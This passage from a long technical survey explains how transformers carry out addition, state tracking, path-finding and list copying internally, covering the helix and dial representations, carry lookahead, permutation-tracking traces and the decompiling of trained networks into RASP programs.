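| 5 | 72 | 216° | 144° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 288° | 252° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 136.8° | 169.2° | 306° | 85 or 185 |

The linear part of the helix separates 85 from 185. No step involves a carry, because the period-10 dial wraps round and the period-100 dial adds the whole numbers.

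Researchers call this the Clock algorithm and first found it in small transformers trained to add and keep only the remainder. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains that one dial is not enough because neighbouring answers score almost as high as the right one. On the period-100 dial, an answer off by 1 scores cos 3.6°, or 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If all four dials count equally, the right answer scores 4 in total and an answer off by 1 scores 1.12.

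Answers that are off by 10 then have the next-highest score, 3.81, because only the period-100 dial distinguishes them from the right answer. GPT-J's mistakes fit this well. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A lost carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common in such sums than other errors, which suggests that the trouble lies in reading the dials.

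The main evidence for the helix comes from activation patching. The experimenters ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then overwrote the activations at that number with those from the original sum. They measured how far this raised the score of the original answer, and repeated the test with simplified versions of the activations:

| What they copied in | Rise in the answer's score |
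|---|---|
| Full activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Dials without the linear part | 6.83 |
| PCA baseline | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The PCA baseline keeps the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The helix also uses nine values but does better, achieving 86% of the full effect. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

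In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

### Do the dials explain the detectors?

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, are enough to get 80% of the sums right when all the others stay at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each neuron's activation function with one formula:

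N(a, b) = the sum over t = a, b and a + b of [ c·t + Σ_T k·cos(2π(t − d)/T) ]

T again takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The strengths c and k and the peak positions d vary across neurons and terms. Replacing the real inputs with these fits kept about 75% of the neurons' performance.

Neurons of this kind would look a lot like the detectors in the bag, and this single template can produce three of the five classes. If the largest term has period 10 and peaks when a + b = 8, the neuron responds most to results that end in 8, which makes it a digit-pattern heuristic. A period of 2 gives a detector for odd or even results. With a period of 100, a peak at 50 and a threshold at 80% of the maximum, the neuron fires for results from 40 to 60 and again from 140 to 160, so it is a range heuristic over sums up to 100.

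The formula does not produce everything Nikankin and colleagues looked for. Their modulo class includes remainders after division by 3, 7 and 11, and the helix has no dial for these. The formula also has no term in a − b, which a detector for identical numbers needs. The fits lose a quarter of the neurons' performance, and each neuron needs 27 fitted values, or about 124,000 for the whole set. The periods repeat from neuron to neuron, but the paper gives no rule for the strengths and peaks, whereas in the Othello program the loops fill in the template's blanks.

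The choice of model matters too. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe in most detail come from Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that these neurons respond differently from those they found in GPT-J, and that the helix for a + b fits Llama3.1-8B less well. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. Their single-neuron results therefore explain many GPT-J neurons that would look like heuristics, but they don't explain the Llama neurons in the same way, so both accounts remain for Llama.

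The largest gap the paper admits is in the central step. The natural way to get the angle of a sum is the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

but the experimenters could not isolate this calculation in the network. They also point to a rival method, the "Pizza" algorithm, which other researchers found in small transformers, and suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods at work. For other kinds of arithmetic the helix is less complete. On multiplication by 1.5 it scored 5.16 in the patching test against 6.65 for the PCA baseline, and on division by 5 it scored 4.55 against 5.24. Models that split numbers into single digits would need extra steps to combine them.

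A straight line could store numbers instead of a helix, but adding on a line demands great precision. The paper fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations and added positions along it. Although the fit was close (R² = 0.997), this method got less than 20% of sums right for answers below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

### Detectors along a curve

Narrow detectors can look unrelated even when they all read from the same curve. Let (x, y) be the position of a sum on the period-10 dial, and give a network ten neurons, one for each k from 0 to 9:

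ReLU(x·cos(36°k) + y·sin(36°k) − 0.9)

If the sum ends in s, the first two terms add up to cos(36°(s − k)). This is 1 when s = k and at most 0.81 otherwise, so each neuron fires for exactly one last digit. A researcher who records only when the neurons fire will list ten separate rules. Plotting the neurons' weights shows ten evenly spaced points on a circle, all given by one formula.

The difference grows when the network computes something. Adding last digits with detectors takes a table of 100 rules, such as "if one number ends in 4 and the other ends in 7, the sum ends in 1". On the dial, the same addition is a rotation.

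Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a case of this in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists only of tokens. The team first broke its activations down into features, which are directions that a separately trained network picks out because few of them are active at once. Ten features responded to the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges.

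Individually, the ten features look like separate range heuristics. The team averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. The ten features sit at intervals along this curve, and combining the two or three that are active at each count closely reproduces all 150 points. Moving the activations to another point in the six-dimensional space changed where the model broke the line, so the curve is part of the model's computation.

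The curve also simplifies the next step, in which the model compares the count with the line width. An attention head rotates either the count curve or the width curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head then responds when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Described in terms of features, the same step is a long list of pairs, such as "35 to 50 characters so far" and "the previous line had 40 to 60". One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted that there would be others with different offsets.

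A description that stops at the list of features can be true and still needlessly complicated, a problem Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But they needed the list to find the curve, since their earlier attempts with probes and patching alone had made little progress. They also warn that this approach is hard to apply to concepts less tidy than a count.

A follow-up on open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found features that rise and fall in turn as position increases. Automatically written labels for these features often missed their role in counting. Missing such a role is a particular risk for any method that describes neurons or features one at a time.

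### Small networks trained only to add

Small adders are easier to take apart than language models. The one-layer transformer that Quirke and Barez trained on 5-digit sums handles each digit of the answer in a parallel stream of its own. To get the digit in column 3, counting from 0 on the right, its three attention heads supply different facts:

- the sum of the two digits in column 3, without any carry
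- whether the digits in column 2 add up to at least 10, exactly 9, or less
- whether the digits in column 1 add up to at least 10

This leaves 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 cases, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores the right digit for each, though they did not verify this. Ablation supports the division of labour between the heads. On sums that need no carry, switching off the head that adds column 3 raised the error measure from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

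In the notation of the lookahead adder, with "exactly 9" as the condition for passing a carry on, the stream computes:

c₃ = g₂ OR (g₁ AND p₂)

The exact rule has one more term, g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂. The network lacks this term, which explains why it handled 45 + 55 but not 445 + 555. The middle digits all use the same scheme, two of them in 5-digit sums and 12 in 15-digit sums. This repeated scheme, with its long terms missing, suggests a truncated algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics.

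Other small networks divide the work differently. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over algorithm in transformers*, located the carry steps in two-layer models. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carry, and the last MLP adds it. Casey Primozic's network for binary addition converts the bits into an analogue value, much like the adder built from weighted sums, and has no separate carry steps of this kind.

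### Looking one digit ahead

Language models that write an answer digit by digit start from the left, so they need the carry before they have worked out the columns that produce it. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look ahead only one digit and guess when the next column adds up to 9, because the carry then depends on columns further right. This predicts an accuracy of 97.4% on the first digit.

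Its own tests on the two Gemma-2 models fall on either side of this figure. With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B got 92.2% of first digits right (a 7.8% error rate) and Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% right (a 1.2% error rate). With random digits, a model with a one-digit limit can get at most about 95.5% right, by always guessing "no carry" in the open cases, so Gemma-2-9B must get some information from digits further right.

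The prediction for longer sums has a similar problem. With four numbers, the carry from the units can be anything from 0 to 3, so more totals in the tens column leave the next carry open. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, and the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The paper predicts 87.8% accuracy for four numbers and treats such figures as an upper bound. The tested models' results follow this bound closely as the number of addends grows. But the calculation assumes a coin flip in every open case. A model that looked one digit ahead and always chose the likelier carry would get about 95% of these carries right with random digits. If the models do no better than the coin flip, the short lookahead cannot be the only cause of their errors.

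Probes give more direct evidence. While Mistral and Gemma-2 were producing the hundreds digit of a sum, probes could read the units digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. This fits a short lookahead, but probing for the carry would be a better test. The carry depends on whether the units digits add up to 10 or more, and a network could keep track of that without keeping the units digit of the answer.

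Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer another explanation for errors near 9. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on sums of three 10-digit numbers, and propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after, and so on, this quantity is:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

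For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The model's activations change smoothly with Φ. Its errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues attribute these errors to noise that pushes the estimate across a threshold. This is a decimal version of the weighted-sum adder that includes every column but has limited precision.

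A noisy complete rule and an exact one-digit lookahead both fail on 147 + 255, where Φ is 1.02, but they differ on 150 + 250. The tens there add up to 10, which settles the carry, so the one-digit lookahead should get it right. But Φ is exactly 1.00, so a small error in the noisy rule would lose the carry. Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes on long sums, which included omitting carries where a column totalled 10, look more like this noise. Mistral and the smaller Gemma-2 model may still have a short lookahead. The five sets of test sums in Baeumel and colleagues don't separate sums where Φ is this close to 1 from sums with easier carries, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

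### Where the dispute stands in 2026

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, which the helix had fitted less well, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114 instead, as one would expect from dials whose periods all divide 100, since these have the same settings for 14 and 114.

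The team traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group pushes the activations in its own direction on that group's dial, and together the pushes point to the angle of the sum. Ablation shows how much the model relies on them:

| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 switched off | Only the 28 left on in layer 18 |
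|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Each of these neurons would look like a heuristic on its own. One of the two with period 2, for instance, responds when both inputs are even. The dials explain why the network has both neurons and how they work together to separate the answer from neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. Switching them off shifts probability to those neighbours. The scheme also helps to identify which neurons are missing from the selection. When only the 28 are left on, most of the extra errors involve two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that they left out some neurons with long periods.

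The study also bears on the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In 17 of the 28 neurons on the hours task, one sum depends mainly on the starting time and the other on the number of hours to add, which would suit the identity for cos(a + b). But in plain addition both sums in each neuron depend on both numbers, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

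The results cover only one layer of one model, and the other layers kept working normally during the ablations. Steering the answer by turning the dials worked on average, but it required amplifying the signal tenfold and failed on some prompts. The study also doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February. With only 28 neurons, counting bits would be weak evidence, for the same reason that it fails on a 4-bit adder. The stronger evidence is that the neurons' outputs combine as a single formula requires.

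Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, start from the bag-of-heuristics account instead. They found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons whether a problem appears in symbols, in words or as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the first format into the second corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This is evidence against a separate mechanism for each format, but it doesn't show whether the neurons implement a bag of heuristics or a single algorithm, since either could handle all three formats. Their classification of the neurons doesn't settle the question either, because it uses the same heuristic types that are in dispute.

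*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. For adding small numbers, though, the evidence has shifted towards one computation. The detectors are real, but at least in GPT-J and in one important layer of Llama, dials explain much of what they do. The helix fits multiplication and division less well, and no one has yet found a compact rule for the neurons that handle them, so a bag of heuristics remains the better description of both.

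An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B could test how much of its addition depends on the dials. Researchers could sort the model's neurons into the five classes, turn every dial in layer 18 by the angle that corresponds to adding 3, and measure how the detectors in later layers respond. If the detectors depend on the dials, "ends in 5" should switch off, "ends in 8" should switch on, and the range detectors should shift by three. Detectors that don't change would belong to some other mechanism, and a large number of them would strengthen the case for a bag of separate heuristics.

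## Identifying a parallel algorithm by how its layers depend on one another

The dispute over arithmetic is hard to settle partly because the same neuron can fit several algorithms. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring which earlier results each layer depends on, without interpreting any neurons. This works because parallel algorithms differ in what they pass from one layer to the next.

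The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. A transformer can compute it in one layer by counting the 1s with attention and using the MLP to work out whether the count is odd. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes another method, in which the first layer finds the parity of each pair of bits, the second combines the pairs into fours, and so on. Both methods give the same answers, so an experimenter cannot tell from the outputs which one a network uses, but can check whether information from distant bits arrives all at once or in stages.

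### Three ways to track a permutation

The best-studied case is permutation tracking. A model reads a series of rearrangements of a few objects and must give their order after each one. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways (the group S₃) and five objects in 120 (S₅). With five objects, the task is NC¹-complete, as is working out a chess position from a list of moves.

The obvious method is sequential. It updates the order after every rearrangement, which takes a network one layer per update.

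The associative method combines rearrangements in groups. Any two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a circuit can combine the fifth and sixth before it has computed the combined effect of the first four. Fast adders use the same property to combine stretches of columns.

Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, L swaps the left two, and R swaps the right two. L followed by R turns ABC into BCA, which moves the first object to the end. R followed by L moves the last object to the front. For eight swaps, the associative method gives:

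| Stage | Results so far |
|---|---|
| Input | L, R, L, R, R, L, L, L |
| After layer 1 (pairs) | First to end; first to end; last to front; no change |
| After layer 2 (fours) | Last to front; last to front |
| After layer 3 (all eight) | First to end |

The circuit computes the final order, BCA, in three layers. A hundred rearrangements take seven layers, because each layer doubles the number combined and seven doublings reach 128. In a transformer, every position combines the rearrangements in the stretch that ends there, so position 8 reads position 7 in the first layer, position 6 in the second and position 4 in the third.

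For three objects, a circuit can also use a constant-depth method, which needs the same number of layers for any input length. Every rearrangement in S₃ consists of some number of first-to-end moves, followed by either one L swap or none. A swap reverses the effect of all later first-to-end moves. The circuit can therefore count the swaps before each move, give the move a plus sign if the count is even or a minus sign if it is odd, add up the signed moves, and take the remainder after division by 3.

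### Why shallow solutions exist

Permutation tracking is an example of a finite automaton, a system with a fixed set of states in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that the associative method works for every finite automaton, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The paper calls any solution whose depth grows more slowly than its input a "shortcut", but such a solution can still be exact.

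Many automata need only constant depth. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which shows that an automaton can be broken down into simple parts, much as a whole number can be broken down into primes. Constant depth is enough if the parts are all counters that wrap round or memory units that an input can set or reset. The carry in binary addition is a memory unit of this kind. S₅ can't be broken down into these parts, and a constant-depth solution for it would disprove the circuit conjecture that implies a limit on transformers in chess.

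To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best model got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same length. Accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences and, for parity, also fell when the share of 1s differed from that in training. The parity models probably count the 1s but have learned which counts are odd only for counts that are common in training. Like the truncated adder, such a model would follow an exact rule but lack its rarest cases.

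Recurrent networks can avoid this problem because they keep the loop, applying the same weights again for each new input. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained such networks to compute the parity of short strings. With enough training data, the internal states merged until only a finite number remained, and the networks then gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 bits.

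### The trace each method should leave

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) turns the differences between these methods into a test. It uses two sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement and so end in different orders. The experimenter runs the model on one sequence and replaces its activations after a chosen layer, at positions 1 to t, with those from the other run. If the final answer switches, the later layers must still be getting information about the first rearrangement from at least one of those positions.

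For eight rearrangements, the shortest stretch that switches the answer should be:

| Activations copied after | Sequential | Associative | One-layer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Layer 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

After layer 2 of the associative method, for example, position 4 holds the combined effect of the first four rearrangements, and position 8 reads it in the next layer, so copying positions 1 to 3 changes nothing. A constant-depth method that needs several layers would show the same jump, but later.

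Each number in the table is how many positions already hold the finished order, so it is also the number of positions where a probe should be able to read that order. After layer 2, this is three positions in a sequential network, four in an associative network and all eight in a network that uses the one-layer method. The sequential and associative methods have the same number after layer 1, so telling them apart takes at least two layers.

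### What the trained models do

Li and colleagues generated one million sequences of 100 rearrangements in both S₃ and S₅, and trained language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on 90% of them. Most experiments began with Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text.

The models fell into two main groups. One group showed the associative trace. The other first computed the parity of the final order, which is whether an odd or even number of swaps produces it, and then found the rest by an associative method. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, and a transformer can compute it in a few layers however long the sequence is. There was no evidence of a sequential method, which would need about 100 layers, or of a fully constant-depth method, although one exists for S₃.

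| Evidence | Associative models | Parity-first models |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The necessary stretch roughly doubles with each layer | The same, but shorter stretches restore everything except parity |
| Probes | Parity is readable only in the last layer, or never | Parity is readable in early layers |
| Attention | Links form a rough tree | Some early heads focus on odd rearrangements |
| Long sequences | Parity and order fail at the same length | Order fails first |
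| Training | Parity and order improve together | Parity comes first |

The patching result is clearest when the pairs of sequences are split by parity. Both groups of models show the same doubling when the two sequences end in orders of the same parity, but when the parities differ, the parity-first models change abruptly around layers 3 to 5, as expected if they have computed parity by then. The attention heads also differ. In a parity-first S₃ model, the strongest head gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model.

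Associative models generally performed better on long sequences and learned faster. Both groups were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, but beyond that their accuracy fell steeply.

The method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-first method if they started from random weights. The order of the training data could also change which method a model learned. Training a model to predict parity beforehand made it more likely to learn the parity-first method. Models that first learned to predict the next item in sequences with uneven, topic-like patterns always learned the associative method, while first training on completely random sequences had no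 effect.

Li and colleagues warn that these traces are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms. The traces show which results the network combines, but not how. To merge two stretches in S₅, a network must find the right product for one of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. It could use a compact rule, a stored table, or heuristics that usually give the right product, and all three would produce the same doubling. In the parity-first models, the second stage was so fragile that the team suspected heuristics or memorisation.

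### Later work on state tracking

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, taught transformers to write out every intermediate state of an automaton, then gradually removed these written steps until the models had to answer directly. With the same number of weights, wide models succeeded more often than deep ones. This suggests a parallel solution, because deep models should have had the advantage if the steps had moved into the layers one by one. Accuracy on unusual inputs got worse as the written steps disappeared.

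Some parallel solutions combine more than two results at a time. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) trained four-layer transformers on a task that resembles following a walker on a grid while keeping a tally. Each step north adds the walker's current distance east to the tally, so four steps east and then four north give 16, while the reverse order gives 0. The models got both the position and the tally right about 98% of the time between steps 17 and 100. Four layers of strict pairing can cover only 16 steps, so these models must combine more than pairs.

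Language models that read ordinary text may not build up states in stages. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what one box contained. At the last word of the question, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box. But the box's earlier contents were no easier to read in earlier layers, as they should be if the model applied the instructions one after another. The model seems to gather all the relevant instructions at once. It handles removals with a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, which causes predictable errors. This looks more like a heuristic than an associative algorithm. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model has less need to track each change when the text names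 the objects, as it does in their task.

### Finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) identified a different algorithm and tested its individual steps in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's connections, then the goal and the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. At each fork, which branch leads to the goal depends on connections further down the tree.

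The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node, and each of the other five layers can then climb one level of the tree. To test this, the team took two trees with the same node at a given height above the goal. They then replaced the output of the attention head responsible for that height on one tree with its output on the other. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept nearly all its performance. This technique, called causal scrubbing, tests what a step computes as well as what it depends on, so it gives stronger evidence than a dependency trace alone.

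Longer paths require more climbing than five layers allow. For these, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the partial paths that overlap. It stores these partial paths at positions whose own content isn't needed, such as commas. Replacing them had no effect on paths of up to four steps and little effect at five, but a significant effect beyond that. For cases that this unrolled loop of climbing steps can't reach, the model also has a heuristic that favours next nodes that are not dead ends. The analysis covers only inputs that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards.

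In related tasks, the range can grow much faster than one step per layer. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) trained transformers to follow a chain of links through a sequence. Four layers could follow about 4 links, five layers 8, and six layers 16.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied path-finding in more general graphs and reconstructed the dependencies without assuming an algorithm in advance. They altered attention links and input features one at a time, kept those that mattered, and traced them back to the input. In almost all cases, the result fitted a method in which each node keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. An untrained model did not show this pattern. The range these sets cover can double with each layer, but the trained models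 often merged smaller sets than they could have. One model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also do searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead. Six layers are therefore enough for nine steps, though this result does not show that training would find such a solution.

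### Circuits that do their work in one step

Dependency traces are much less informative for a lookahead adder, because nearly all the dependence is in the layer with the AND terms. Patching could still rule out a ripple-carry design, where information moves one column at a time, and a Kogge–Stone design, where its range doubles with each layer. It could also reveal a truncated adder, because if a carry never responds to columns 12 or more places to its right, the terms with more than 10 propagates are missing.

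But patching could not distinguish a lookahead adder from one that uses weighted sums, a lookup table or a bag of heuristics, since all of these can read every lower column in a single step. Changing a distant column affects the carry only if the columns in between pass it on, but this is true of any correct adder, so it doesn't help identify the design.

The legal-move half of Othello-GPT poses the same problem. Each of its checks reads several squares of a board that the network stores at a single position, so there is no chain of positions to trace. Repeated templates and coverage, or programs extracted from the weights, give better evidence for circuits like these. Dependency tests work better on the half that tracks disc colours, because its layers build on boards that earlier layers have only partly worked out.

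## Recovering a short program from trained weights

Researchers who trace how a network performs a task usually end up with a circuit, a diagram of which components feed into which, and it normally describes one kind of input. Suppose a network has to copy a list of distinct numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. After writing 23, it must find 23 in the original list and write the number that follows. That number could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit for this task connects the output to every position, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. The diagram has four such connections for a four-number list and 50 for a 50-number list, but it doesn't show that they all do the same job.

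The one-line program "find the position just after an earlier copy of the current number" can cover lists of every length. Only a description of this kind shows that the checks share a rule, because the same text has to generate the right checks at every length, as uniformity requires of a circuit family. The corresponding behavioural test is length generalisation, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network with a separate set of checks for each length in its training data would have none for longer lists.

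### Compiling programs into weights

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced it in 2021. This three-line program computes, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
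frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line tests each token separately, which an MLP can do. The second pairs every position with itself and all earlier ones, and the third averages the test results over those pairs. Together, the last two lines describe one attention head. For the input x, a, c, x, the program gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. No line includes the length of the text. On 100 tokens, the second line covers 5,050 pairs of positions.

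Turning such a program into a network is easier than recovering one from trained weights. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. Researchers already know the algorithm in each compiled network, so they can check an interpretability method's findings against the original program.

Compiled networks also show why outputs alone cannot identify a program. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two programs that detect the letter pair "ab". One checks both letters with a single joint rule. The other tests separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the answers. On all 30 strings of one to four letters, the compiled networks give the same output at all 98 positions.

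Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to run the compiler backwards. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a second transformer to read the weights and write the program. They then tested it on 1,000 new programs:

| The recovered program | Share |
|---|---|
| Compiles | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 73% |
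| Is identical to the original | 26% |

Many of the programs that differ from the original are therefore still correct. In one example, the two versions used different formulas for removing a minus sign from a count, but the count could never be negative, so the difference had no effect. Different programs often give the same outputs. In a sample of 10,000 random programs, about 60% matched at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were duplicates.

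This decompiler would not work on trained networks, because compiled weights are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, whereas training produces dense, irregular weights. The decompiler is also about 1,000 times as large as the networks it reads. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead modified the transformer before training so that they could convert the trained network into a program. Because they built the network to hold a program, it is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

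### Decompiling an ordinary network

Huang and colleagues start from small transformers of the GPT-2 design, trained in the standard way, and work in three steps.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a program without simplifying it. The program begins with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. In the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of a token code and a position code, so an attention score between two positions is a product of two sums:

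(token part + position part) × (token part + position part)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a line of the program with its own table of numbers. The table for the token–token term has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly 23 attends to 24. The original weight matrices are much harder to read because a single dimension of the residual stream usually has no meaning on its own.

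Repeating this for later layers gives every path through the network its own variable. A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. But with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers. The fourth layer compares every pair of its 2,000 input variables in each of its four heads, which takes 16 million of the 16,201,616 lines in the complete translation of one such network.

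The translation is exact only if the scaling factor in layer normalisation is constant. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP part of a transformer, by a factor that depends on the whole vector, and this mixes the contributions of different paths. Huang and colleagues replace the factor with a constant and check whether the network still gives the same answers.

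The second step is causal pruning, which puts an adjustable gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, so the connection carries no information about the input. An optimiser closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to those of the original network. The pruning proceeds in stages to avoid writing out millions of lines, starting with connections between whole components, then the paths that remain, and finally the separate terms of each attention score.

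Varying the pressure to close gates produces a range of programs, from long and accurate to short and rough. The team measures agreement, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer at every scored position. A network counts as decompiled if some program reaches 90% agreement, and the team keeps the shortest program that does.

The third step replaces the learned tables and MLPs with simple operations from a small library wherever agreement stays high enough. One operation attends to matching tokens, another attends one position back, and a third keeps only the largest entry of a vector. If nothing in the library fits, the method simplifies the table by rounding its entries and setting unneeded ones to zero, and a person has to interpret the result.

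### Two extracted programs

The shortest example comes from networks trained to name the most frequent letter in a string:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

*Decompiling Transformers*, a web page about the work, explains the program line by line. The empty brackets mean that the head gives every position equal weight, so a1 holds each letter's share of the string. The second line uses each share as that letter's score, and the third converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside the markers around the string, "banana" gives shares of 3/6 for a, 2/6 for n and 1/6 for b, so the answer is a. The four-layer network's translation of 16 million lines shrank to these three, and so did the 56-line full translation of a one-layer network.

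Copying a list without repeats takes six lines, leaving out the special treatment of markers:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Lines 1 and 2 record, at each position, the number that came just before. Lines 3 and 4 look for a position where that record matches the current number and fetch the number stored there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the match is at 6, because 23 came before it. The last two lines output the 6. The bias favours the end marker, so the network outputs that marker when the search finds no match.

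A circuit of logic gates would need a separate check for each combination of output position, list position and number, such as "the current number is 23, and 23 came just before position 3". With 50 output positions, 50 list positions and 150 possible numbers, that makes 375,000 checks, all of which come from line 3. Theorists had already proposed this mechanism for copying, and other researchers had found it in language models, where they call it an induction head. The decompiler recovered it without a hypothesis about the task, although its library contains the two matching operations.

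The number of lines in a program is a poor measure of its description length, because a single line can contain a lot of detail. The sorting program has only five lines, but the first includes a learned table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or 22,500 entries. The table clearly favours the smallest number larger than the current one, but nothing in the library reproduces it. Across the published programs, library operations replaced 34% of the tables used for attention, 30% of those used for output scores, and only 19% of the MLPs. A line with an unexplained MLP could contain a long list of unrelated checks.

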